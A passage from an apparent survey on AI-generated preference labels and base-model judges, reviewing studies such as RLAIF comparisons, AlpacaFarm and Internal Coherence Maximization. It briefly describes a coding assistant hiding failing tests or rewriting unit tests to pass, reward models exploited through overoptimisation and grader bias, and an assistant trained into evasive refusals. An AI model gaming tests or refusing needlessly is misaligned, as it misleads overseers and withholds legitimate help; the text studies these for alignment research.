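The usual shortcut with a chat model is to give it an expert persona, through an instruction such as "You are an expert in biology". *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine instruction-tuned models on 27 tasks with checkable answers. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37% of the tasks when the persona matched the topic of each question. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, had larger effects and could lower a model's accuracy by almost 30 percentage points.

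Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that personas hurt performance on factual knowledge, lowering MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0% with a minimal persona and to 66.3% with a long one. But personas improved writing and extracting information from text, and a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found that they made answers deeper but less clear.

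These experiments tested how well models answer questions, so they are only indirect evidence about judging. They do suggest that a persona that makes a model write more like an expert may also make it favour responses that sound expert. Hu and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have fallen because the persona activated instruction-following at the expense of factual recall. If so, a base model might not have this problem, since it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. But Hu and colleagues tested only post-trained models, as did Luz de Araujo and colleagues, so the question is still open for base models, which the bet is about.

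### Building a pair with a known winner

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for a verdict on which answer is better by changing the prompt. If the user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, a model might write a similar question about a cotton shirt and answer that one well. Advice to put the shirt in a hot wash is fluent and sensible, but it doesn't answer the user's question, so it should lose to a normal answer about the carpet.

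The researchers used these pairs to train a judge. For each pair, a model wrote 15 judgments with reasoning, and they kept one that picked the known winner. If none did, they dropped the pair. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B Instruct on the kept judgments, had the improved judge write new ones, and repeated the process. After five rounds, the judge's RewardBench score had risen from 75.4 to 88.3. The same procedure with human labels from HelpSteer2 reached 87.0.

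The gains were smaller on tests of agreement with human preferences. Agreement with held-out HelpSteer2 labels rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. This may be because the constructed pairs train a judge more to spot answers that miss the question than to choose between two answers that address it. The filter may add to this problem because it drops the pairs that the judge always gets wrong, which include hard pairs as well as faulty ones whose "worse" answer is actually fine.

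*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the differences between the responses more varied. A model writes one response, the second is set to be better or worse, and the model then rewrites the first response accordingly, using written criteria such as accuracy and coverage. In the paper's example, the post is about an expensive tow that a police officer arranged for the poster's parents. A good summary mentions that the parents had already called a breakdown service themselves, and the worse version leaves that out.

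This replaces one kind of error with another. A prompted judge labels natural responses but sometimes gets the label wrong, while RMBoost fixes the label but may produce responses that the assistant would never write. Shen and colleagues show that training on such pairs is like giving each natural pair a weight of

P(second response | prompt, first response, label, instruction) / P(second response | prompt)

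A weight near 1 means the rewritten response is about as likely as it would have been without the instruction.

The trade was worthwhile in the RMBoost experiments. With Google's PaLM 2-L as the generator for both methods, reward models trained only on RMBoost pairs were more accurate than those trained only on prompted labels in all 12 combinations of dataset and reward model. In all 12, they were also less accurate than those trained on the original labels. On Reddit summaries, for instance, the smallest Gemini model reached 68.8% accuracy with prompted labels, 71.5% with RMBoost and 74.6% with human labels. The test pairs came from the same source as the original labels, which favours those labels. In the four combinations that used the UltraFeedback dataset, the original labels came from GPT-4 rather than humans.

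Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, instead relied on an existing preference model. The assistant writes 64 responses to a prompt, the preference model ranks them in a tournament, and the best and worst become the new pair. An imperfect scorer is more likely to be right about the two extremes than about two responses of similar quality. If its probability for every pair is within ε of the truth, then with enough responses the chosen pair has the correct label with probability at least

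1 − 2ε

If some pair has a practically certain winner, at least 1 − 2ε of the labels are correct, which is 80% when ε is 0.1. The bound uses 2ε because the scorer may overrate the pair it picks by up to ε and underrate the clearest available pair by as much.

In an experiment with Reddit summaries, when the scorer labelled just two responses per prompt, training on the new pairs lowered a reward model's accuracy from 70.9% to 70.2%. Pairing the best and worst of 64 responses instead raised it to 72.5%. For comparison, earlier research had found that doubling the amount of human data adds about one point. Picking extremes can also select responses whose quality the scorer badly misjudges. Pace and colleagues found no decline as the number of responses grew to 64, but the gains were smaller when the original scorer was less accurate.

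### Where the information in the label comes from

| Method | Main source of the label's information | Does it need a post-trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted comparison | The written principle, interpreted with knowledge from pretraining | No, unless the judge writes out its reasoning |
| Few-shot prompting | The answers in the examples, and pretraining | No |
| Expert author | The pretraining text | No, but most persona tests used one |
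| Self-Taught Evaluators | The construction: which prompt each response answers | Yes, an instruction-tuned one |
| RMBoost | The construction and the written criteria | In practice, since the model must follow detailed instructions |
| West-of-N | An earlier preference model | The assistant had fine-tuning, and the scorer needs preference labels |

The source of the information limits what a larger base model can add. In West-of-N, a better assistant would write better responses, but the old scorer would still rank them and repeat any errors it learned from its training labels. In RMBoost, much depends on the criteria a person writes. When Shen and colleagues added RMBoost pairs to human labels for question answering, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.0%, but without the definitions of the criteria it stayed at 63.7%. On the other two datasets, removing the definitions lowered accuracy by less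 than two points.

Having the base model write as an expert author relies most on pretraining and has the least direct evidence behind it. *Constitutional AI* used pretrained judges but also gave them principles and worked examples, so its results don't separate the contribution of pretraining from that of the prompt. Giving the same prompts to a base model and its chat version would isolate the effect of post-training, and removing the principles or the examples would show how much each contributes.

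## What did the first direct comparisons of AI and human feedback find?

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups trained assistants on labels from models and on labels from people, then compared the results. The models' labels usually worked about as well as crowdworkers' labels and cost far less, which supports the weak form of the bet. The strong form had less support, and one group argued that AI feedback had mostly been making up for weak demonstrations.

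### Synthetic labels for harm, human labels for help

In *Constitutional AI*, the reward model learned harmlessness from 182,831 comparisons labelled by a pretrained model, and helpfulness from 135,296 labelled by crowdworkers. The comparison assistant, trained by ordinary RLHF, used crowdworker labels for both. Crowdworkers then talked to two assistants at a time and chose the better reply at each turn. The researchers converted more than 18,000 of these choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. At a given level of helpfulness, the assistant trained with synthetic harmlessness labels scored as more harmless than the comparison assistant.

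A change in instructions also affected the comparison. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked workers only to judge harm. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is harmless, so the labels rewarded evasion. The crowdworkers who graded the finished assistants were told that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the request and explained its objection. The RLHF assistant therefore lost points for evasiveness it had learned from its labels. Its harmlessness score fell late in training, and the researchers suspect this was because it grew more evasive. Consistent with that explanation, a model trained to predict how harmful people would find a conversation gave both assistants steadily better scores during training.

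Before reinforcement learning, the researchers also fine-tuned the synthetic-label assistant on answers that a helpful assistant had written, criticised against the principles and then revised. The RLHF assistant started from a plain pretrained model, so some of the gap may come from this extra fine-tuning.

The experiment therefore shows a practical advantage of synthetic labels, but not that a pretrained model judged harm better than crowdworkers would have under the same instructions. When Anthropic decided that evasion was a fault, it could write that into the principles and relabel everything, while the old human labels still reflected the old instructions. But too much training on the new labels made the assistant preachy, and it told people who had sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

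### The same pairs with different labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They took existing pairs of responses and trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model with instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts (about 92,000 comparisons), helpful dialogue (over 40,000) and harmless dialogue (also over 40,000).

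People ranked the results without knowing in advance which was longer or shorter, but length can still sway them. Both trained models wrote summaries more than 20% longer than the starting model's. The researchers therefore also estimated what each win rate would have been at equal length, shown here in brackets:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
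| Human labels against the starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

Before the length adjustment, the head-to-head results did not differ significantly from 50%. For harmless dialogue, raters judged each reply separately. They rated 64% of the starting model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained with human labels and 88% for the model trained with AI labels. The difference between the two trained models was significant.

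Noise in the human labels is a more likely cause of that lead than evasion. The labels came from Anthropic's earlier data collection, but the raters in this study only had to say whether a reply was harmful, so an evasive reply should have passed. The reward model trained on human labels predicted 72.1% of held-out human labels for harmlessness, compared with 76.0% for helpfulness and 79.3% for summaries, so the harmlessness labels may have been less consistent. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

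On all three tasks, reward models trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human labels less often than those trained on human labels. For helpfulness, the model trained on AI labels agreed 67.8% of the time, more than eight points below the one trained on human labels, yet the assistants trained with the two reward models tied. A developer who had compared only reward model accuracy would have rejected the AI labels.

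The AI labels were also cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label would cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, including a second query with the responses in reverse order. They estimated $0.67 for a human label from Google Cloud's annotation service. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up the labelling or training the annotators. In 2026, Lambert estimated that human labels cost more than a hundred times as much as AI labels.

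### Why a simulator needed noisy labels

In *AlpacaFarm*, also from 2023, Dubois, Li and colleagues tried to imitate crowd labels, including their flaws, so that other researchers could test training methods without hiring annotators. Their simulated annotators cut the cost of an experiment from $3,150 to $70.

A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, almost as often as another crowdworker did (66%). But with crowd labels, pushing the reward higher improved the assistant for a while and then made it worse, a problem known as overoptimisation. Assistants trained on GPT-4's labels did not show this decline, so a researcher using those labels would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

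Dubois and colleagues suspected that inconsistency among the crowdworkers was part of the reason. A crowdworker's label differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with about 10% for repeated GPT-4 labels. The researchers therefore built 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Overoptimisation returned, mostly because of the flips. The simulator then ranked methods almost exactly as the human pipeline did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the ready-made models.

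This suggests that noisy labels can also leave a reward model with errors that an assistant soon learns to exploit. More consistent labels might then allow longer training. But in that experiment, GPT-4 also graded the assistants trained on its labels. An assistant that had learned to exploit GPT-4's biases would have kept winning, so those biases could partly explain why no decline appeared.

With people as graders, the human labels did better. The crowdworkers compared each assistant's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model:

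| Training, starting from the same LLaMA 7B model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 44% |
| PPO with human labels | 55% |
| PPO with labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| PPO with the noisy simulated labels | 43% |

The five-point lead of human labels over GPT-4 labels is suggestive, at about twice its likely sampling error. The graders were also crowdworkers, who tended to prefer long answers, and an assistant trained on crowd labels would have learned that preference directly.

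### Fourteen datasets under one recipe

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared datasets that other groups had already released. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open assistant, on 14 preference datasets (counting two versions of UltraFeedback) and tested it on 11 benchmarks. The training method was direct preference optimisation, or DPO. These are some of the average scores:

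| Dataset | Who judged | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, separate scores for each quality | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | A model | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer, separate scores for each quality | Human annotators | 9,270 | 58.0 |
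| StackExchange | Users' votes | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Crowdworkers | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Volunteer users | 34,269 | 51.5 |

The best synthetic dataset beat the best human one by 2.9 points. Dataset size didn't explain the lead. When Ivison and colleagues cut HH-RLHF, a human dataset, down to the size of the synthetic UltraFeedback, UltraFeedback led by 3.2 points with DPO and 4.3 with PPO.

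But the datasets differ in their prompts, responses and instructions as well as in who judged the pairs. HelpSteer's annotators scored qualities such as helpfulness and correctness separately, and training on its 9,270 pairs worked as well as training on HH-RLHF's 158,530. In UltraFeedback, separate scores also did slightly better than a single overall score. How a developer asks for a judgment may therefore matter as much as whether a person or a model gives it. Training on the 2024 votes of Chatbot Arena's volunteers lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, so the volunteers seem to have valued different qualities from the ones the benchmarks measure.

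The two AlpacaFarm datasets, one labeled by humans and the other by GPT-4, are the closest to a controlled comparison. Training on GPT-4's labels scored 0.7 points higher than training on human labels, but the GPT-4 set had twice as many pairs, and neither set changed the assistant much.

UltraFeedback's lead also depends on which benchmarks count. In factuality, reasoning and coding, fixed answers or test programs determine the score. Averaged over those three categories, UltraFeedback scores 50.7, and PRM800k, a human-annotated set of maths solutions, scores 50.5. Almost all of the synthetic lead therefore comes from truthfulness, safety and instruction following, where models do at least some of the grading. The grading models may give higher scores to answers shaped by another model's labels. The lead could also be concentrated in these categories because preference training mostly changes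 how an assistant answers and teaches it few new facts, so any set of labels would make its largest difference there.

### Better labels or a better teacher?

In 2024, Sharma, Keh and colleagues pointed out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that popular open recipes often used GPT-3.5 to write the demonstrations for the first stage of training, but the stronger GPT-4 to judge pairs of responses. The assistant might therefore improve during preference training mainly because a weaker model had written its demonstrations.

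The researchers tested this with about 46,000 prompts and several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. They trained one version of each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then on GPT-4's preference labels for the other 90%. They trained another version to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

Preference training helped, often by more than ten percentage points over GPT-3.5 demonstrations alone. But imitating GPT-4's answers worked at least as well for every base model. When GPT-4 wrote both the demonstrations and the labels, preference training added little or nothing. Experiments with Claude in GPT-4's place gave similar results. The test should have favoured AI feedback, because the same model, with the same prompt, supplied the labels and graded the finished assistants.

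Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible cause with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th, and the preference labels follow the true reward. Preference training improves the student but leaves it well below the teacher. The reason lies in the KL penalty, which ties the new model to the old one. The best policy under that penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

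old probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the student writes a mediocre answer half the time and an excellent one once in 100,000 attempts. If the excellent answer's reward is higher by 0.5 and β is 0.1, training multiplies its odds against the mediocre one by e^5, or about 148. The excellent answer is still about 340 times less likely than the mediocre one. So even perfect labels can do little to promote an answer that the student almost never writes. Lowering β would help in theory, but it would also let the student exploit errors in the reward model.

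Given this critique, a win over a starting model is weak evidence of label quality. In the summarisation experiment of Lee and colleagues, the starting model had learned from summaries by Reddit users, and raters preferred the output of both trained models to those summaries about 80% of the time. Such weak demonstrations left plenty of room for improvement. The tie between AI and human labels is stronger evidence, because both trained models began with the same demonstrations.

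A stronger judge can't account for all the gains, either. When Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge for an assistant of the same size, people still preferred the trained assistant's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. For helpful dialogue, they skipped the reward model and had the starting model score the answers during training. The trained model won 66% of comparisons with the starting model. No stronger model was involved, so judging must have drawn on something that the model's ordinary answers didn't use.

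Ivison and colleagues also found signs that the labels mattered. They split UltraFeedback by the quality of the models that wrote the responses. Training on 10,000 pairs from the strongest models gave an average score of 57.3, and training on the same number from the weakest gave 57.5. If the trained model had mainly been imitating good answers, responses from the strongest models should have helped more. But GPT-4 scored the responses in both groups, so its judgments could still have passed on some of its skill.

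Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two detailed answers than to write one, so human preferences can reward answers better than the annotators would write. A model, by contrast, may need less compute to write an answer than to read and compare two. Lambert reports that synthetic data has since largely replaced human-written demonstrations, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

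Imitation also requires a better model to imitate. The developer of the strongest available model doesn't have one, so the most relevant experiments for that developer are those in which a model judged an assistant of its own size.

### What the comparisons could not show

Most of these judges were post-trained. OpenAI had used human feedback to train GPT-4, which supplied the labels for UltraFeedback and many of those in AlpacaFarm. If GPT-4 ties with crowdworkers, it may be because it learned to judge from people like them. PaLM 2 Large had no reinforcement learning, but Lee and colleagues chose the prompts that made its labels agree best with human labels on a few thousand examples. *Constitutional AI* used a pretrained judge, but the changed instructions and the head start make its comparison with human labels harder to interpret.

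The comparisons were also limited by who graded them. Crowdworkers or models judged most of the finished assistants, and none of the main comparisons used specialists. If a synthetic label corrected a mistake that crowdworkers couldn't see, they wouldn't rate the resulting assistant any higher for it. Their taste could also outweigh real differences in ability. In the experiment of Dubois and colleagues, the small LLaMA model trained on human labels beat Davinci003 55% of the time, while ChatGPT beat it 53% of the time. The researchers attributed this to having asked ChatGPT to keep its answers short. Using a model as the grader removes the influence of crowdworkers' taste, but the grader may share the biases of the model that made the labels. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), still lists the effect of a judge's bias on later training as a key question.

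These studies also didn't test what happens when a developer spends the savings from AI labelling on more labels. Lee and colleagues used the same pairs for both kinds of label, so they had no more AI labels than human ones, even though the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. The closest test was the AlpacaFarm comparison by Ivison and colleagues, where GPT-4 had labelled twice as many pairs as the crowdworkers. The assistant trained on GPT-4's labels scored 0.1 points higher than it had before that training.

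## Can a base model that labels its own data beat human annotators?

Most judges in the comparisons from 2022 to 2024 had already learned from people. In June 2025, Wen and colleagues came much closer to testing a base model's own judgments. They had a base model label a dataset without human labels or help from a chat model, then trained it on those labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), is the search that produced the Llama labels for Alpaca.

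### Scoring a whole set of labels

A prompted judge labels one pair at a time, while ICM scores complete sets of labels and searches for the set with the highest score.

The main part of the score is mutual predictability, which measures how well the base model can guess each label from all the others. The prompt contains the other labelled examples followed by the example in question, and the researcher reads off the probability that the model gives to its label. The sum of the logarithms is

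P(D) = Σ log P(label i | example i, all the other labelled examples)

The other part, I(D), counts logical contradictions. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true, and two solutions to a maths problem can't both be right if their final answers differ. The full score is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts against contradictions.

For example, suppose the dataset consists of four statements about a coding assistant:

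1. Admitting that a unit test still fails is better than hiding the failure.
2. Hiding the failure is better than admitting it.
3. Fixing the code is better than rewriting the unit test so that it passes.
4. Rewriting the unit test is better than fixing the code.

Here are four ways to label them, with invented probabilities and α set to 10:

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Contradictions | Score |
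|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false (honest) | 0.90 | 0 | −4.2 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.92 | 2 | −5.3 |
| False, true, false, true (reversed) | 0.80 | 0 | −8.9 |
| True, false, false, true (mixed) | 0.60 | 0 | −20.4 |

The mixed labels contain no contradiction, but they reward honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, so they are hard to predict from one another. Marking everything true gives the most predictable labels, which lose only because they contain two contradictions. The reversed labels also express a single idea, roughly that whatever looks like success is better. Since the formula doesn't refer to honesty, they score lower than the honest labels only because the example assumes that this idea is less natural to the base model.

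The researchers usually started with α at 50. At that value, marking everything true would get the higher score in this example, −18.7 versus −21.1, so the penalty alone is weak protection against such a solution.

### The search for the best labels

With two possible labels per example, 2,000 examples have 2^2000 possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM builds up a good one step by step:

1. The researcher picks a few examples and gives them random labels.
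2. The base model labels another example, or relabels an old one, with the rest of the labelled set in its prompt.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, the algorithm tries the consistent combinations and takes the one with the highest score.
4. If the total score has risen, the change stays. If it has fallen, the change stays with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.
5. When every example has a label, the researcher fine-tunes the base model on the result.

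Step 4 comes from simulated annealing, a standard search technique that accepts some bad moves early on so that the search doesn't get stuck. The usual rule accepts a fall of d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that drops over time. ICM lowers T from 10 to 0.01, so a fall of 5 points has a 61% chance of being accepted at first and almost none at the end.

The search can recover from bad initial labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, starting with entirely wrong labels caused only a moderate drop in accuracy. The consistency rule mattered more for preference data. Without it, the search on Alpaca almost always ended with the same label on every example.

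### Why coherent labels might also be correct

ICM uses no external information about whether its labels are true. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining supplies the missing supervision. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability when the model gives the answers in sequence, conditioning each on the earlier ones. If three labels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their joint probability is 0.36, and a code based on the model could record them in about 1.5 bits. Labels with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 would take 4.3 bits. Choosing the more coherent set therefore means preferring the simpler explanation, where simpler means that it takes fewer bits to encode using the base model.

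Their main theorem is about a learner with some true labels and many unlabelled examples. Among methods that penalise long descriptions, the one with the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy measures length using the model closest to the process that produced the true labels. They argue that in practice, a pretrained model is the closest one available.

The theorem doesn't quite cover ICM, because it assumes that the learner has some true labels. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture for the case with none. ICM also predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones, so the labels can support one another circularly. In the example above, each "true" is likely when the other three labels are "true", even if the model would not have chosen "true" for the first statement alone.

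The theory also shows that the method would fail if most of a model's training text repeated the same misconception, because labels that fit the misconception would be coherent too.

### Results on small benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3 base models on three tasks. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether an answer is true, and in Alpaca, which of two responses is better. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels roughly matched fine-tuning on golden labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, whose golden labels come from known answers. It also beat fine-tuning on crowd labels.

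On Alpaca, the base model's labels beat human labels by 2.5 points (68.0% against 65.5%). The training set had 2,048 examples. The test set had 933, which gives each score a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the lead is only suggestive.

A control experiment went against the rule of thumb that random errors do less harm than patterned ones. The researchers made a second set of labels that was exactly as accurate as ICM's but had its errors scattered at random. Llama models prompted with ICM's labels did substantially better than those prompted with the control set. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. ICM's mistakes may be ones the model would have made anyway, while random mistakes add confusion. However, the experiment used prompts, which hold far fewer examples than a large training run, so random errors had less chance to cancel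 out.

ICM beat people by the widest margin at guessing an author's gender, which few people are good at. The task was to read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and pick the one more likely to be the man's. Five native English speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing, hired through Upwork, were right about 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, close to the result with golden labels. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the golden labels didn't depend on anyone's judgment and could be used to test whether a model beat people.

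But guessing an author's gender is quite different from judging an answer, because it depends on faint statistical patterns in word choice, which next-token training directly rewards a model for learning. The annotators also had no special training in the task. The result shows that a base model's labels can be much better than people's, but it doesn't show that this holds for judgments of helpfulness or truth.

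### The Claude experiments

ICM puts many labelled examples in one prompt, so it can't handle long inputs, and a single example of assistant training data can take thousands of tokens. For such data, the researchers developed a variant that replaces prompting with fine-tuning. The base model first labels everything. The researchers then split the data into several parts, train a copy of the model on all but one part, and have it relabel the part it didn't see. If two labels conflict, they keep the one the model is more confident in and change the other to match. After relabelling every part, they repeat the process, without ever computing the ICM score.

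The first experiment with production data used small models from Anthropic. A reward model built on Claude 3 Haiku scored 75.0% on RewardBench with ICM's labels and 72.2% with human labels. The researchers used each reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model for 20,000 episodes. The assistant trained with ICM's labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the one trained with human labels. Both were much weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which beat the human-label assistant 92% of the time.

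A later version of the paper replaced this with a harder test, the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment. Anthropic already had production-grade human labels for the 5,000 preference pairs. The researchers trained one reward model on those labels and another on the base model's labels for the same pairs. They then trained an assistant against each reward model for 250,000 episodes. The two assistants tied on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

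This is the best evidence so far that a base model's labels can replace good human ones, not just cheap crowd labels. Both assistants started from the same base model and both reward models used the same pairs, so the comparison avoids most of the problems with earlier studies. Although the assistants tied, the reward model trained on human labels scored higher on RewardBench on average. It reached 66% on two difficult parts of the benchmark, one for chat and one for maths, where most of the other reward models were close to chance. It had learned something from the human labels that the base model didn't readily supply. The researchers give a similar explanation for maths, where good outside labels can add to what a model has already learned.

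A production reward model scored the assistants, which limits what the tie can prove. If it had learned largely from annotators, it would tend to favour the assistant trained on annotators' labels, which would make the tie more impressive. But like the crowdworkers who graded earlier assistants, it couldn't score an assistant higher for avoiding mistakes that annotators miss. It could also have weaknesses that one assistant exploited more than the other. Blind grading by experts would have been a better test.

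The average also depends on how much of the test is maths, which favoured the human labels, and how much is chat, which favoured the synthetic ones. The synthetic labels' loss in maths and coding may matter less to developers than it seems, because programs can often check those answers without preference labels.

### How much simpler methods recover

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, which re-examined ICM on the same datasets and in similar settings to find which parts of the method produced its results. The study was not entirely independent of the original, since they did the research under Anthropic's fellowship and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

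They measured each method by how much of a gap it closed:

(accuracy with the method − accuracy with no examples) / (accuracy with golden labels − accuracy with no examples)

The simplest method put a few examples in the prompt and randomly labelled half of them true and half false. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from about 51% to 61%, while golden labels raised it to about 68%. Random labels therefore closed about 59% of the gap just by showing the model the task and the answer format.

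The next method was bootstrapping. The model labels some examples with no help, those predictions become the examples in the next prompt, and the process repeats. The researchers combined this with a consistency rule. For Alpaca, the model rates both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", and the statement with the higher rating becomes the true one. These were the results across GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca:

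| Method | Share of the gap closed by prompting | Share closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with the consistency rule | 83–100% | 91–99% |

For the fine-tuning column, the researchers trained the model on each method's predictions. Choosing only the most confident predictions for the next prompt helped little after the first round. On Alpaca and GSM8K, even the model's unaided predictions, once made consistent, were almost as good for fine-tuning as golden labels. The Alpaca rule compares the two statements in a pair, much like averaging a judge's verdict over both orders. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that this averaging was a large improvement by itself.

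The elaborate search therefore seems to add little. Mutual predictability may still matter indirectly, because each bootstrapping round chooses labels that fit the earlier ones. Wen and colleagues' fine-tuning variant for long inputs is close to bootstrapping with a consistency rule, so doubts about the original search don't directly apply to it.

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code and could not reproduce the published results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the author-gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. They had confirmed their settings with the original researchers, and others reported similar problems. Stopping the search when accuracy peaks would not be a fair solution, because finding the peak requires the golden labels that the method is supposed to do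 without.

The search is also slow. To check one new label, the model has to predict every label already in the set, so the number of runs grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 or so runs, and 2,048 examples take at least 2.1 million. The search took hours to label 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B on four high-end chips. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

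On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule leaked information about the correct labels. Wen and colleagues wrote that the rule prevented two different answers to the same question from both being labeled correct. But Shrivastava and colleagues report that in the experiment, the rule used the golden labels to decide which answers had to agree. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. The proposed answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the golden label "false", so the rule forces all four to share a label. A model that knows the British government sits in London then gets the other three right without needing to know anything about them. The re-examination kept this rule to make the results comparable, so its own TruthfulQA figures may also be too high.

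A smaller flaw was that the original prompts ended with a stray space. Llama models usually treat a space as the start of the next word, so after a stray space they tend to continue with a number. The model completed "The capital of France is" with Paris, but when the prompt ended with a space, it continued with "1300KM from Spain". Removing the space slightly improved the results with no examples and improved those with random labels more. On the author-gender task, the re-examination found that the base model scored about 75% with no examples, compared with roughly 65% in the original paper. The researchers couldn't fully explain the difference, but the higher figure means the model needed very little help to beat the human annotators.

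These findings suggest that the base model is more capable than it first appeared, but they also weaken the evidence from the original experiment. If simple prompting achieves most of the improvement that golden labels do, the model already had the relevant knowledge and it was easy to elicit. But on Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labeled example came within one percentage point of prompts full of golden labels, so a developer can't learn much from that benchmark about whether people or models are better judges.

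The training sets were also small, with about 2,000 examples, and golden labels outperformed the model's own when the researchers used about 30,000. All three datasets were roughly balanced and had clear right answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used datasets without such advantages, and no technique they tried performed reliably.

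### Moral judgments

A separate team, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, had more success with the original algorithm, ICM. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), they applied it to four open base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One dataset was a sample of 2,024 yes-or-no items from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels.

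Fine-tuning on ICM's labels matched fine-tuning on human labels for most tasks in ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios. ICM did best on everyday morality, where the accuracy of Mistral 7B's labels rose from 67% to 96%. The same model's label accuracy rose only from 49% to 60% on ICM's worst task, comparing how pleasant two outcomes were.

The human-label baseline used chat models, while the ICM models started from base models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of post-training. The golden labels also came from crowds, so this test can't detect moral judgment that is better than the crowd's.

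In a third test, models judged whether people from 213 social groups have, or should have, various human rights. ICM cut the average failure rate to 4.1%, from 12.0% for base models and 9.9% for chat models. The benchmark measures how consistently a model affirms the same rights for everyone, so a method that favours uniform labels has a built-in advantage.

### Checking the steps of a solution

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to mathematical reasoning. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an ordinary reward model scores the whole answer. To train a process reward model, researchers normally need either people to mark the first wrong step in thousands of solutions or known final answers from which to infer those marks.

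The researchers instead had a language model score every possible position of the first error. For each position, they inserted a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the supposed error, then added the log probabilities the model assigned to those signs. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to a plus after step 1 and a 70% probability to a minus after step 2. A first error at step 2 then scores ln(0.9) + ln(0.7), or −0.46. A first error at step 1 scores ln(0.1), or −2.3, so step 2 is much more plausible.

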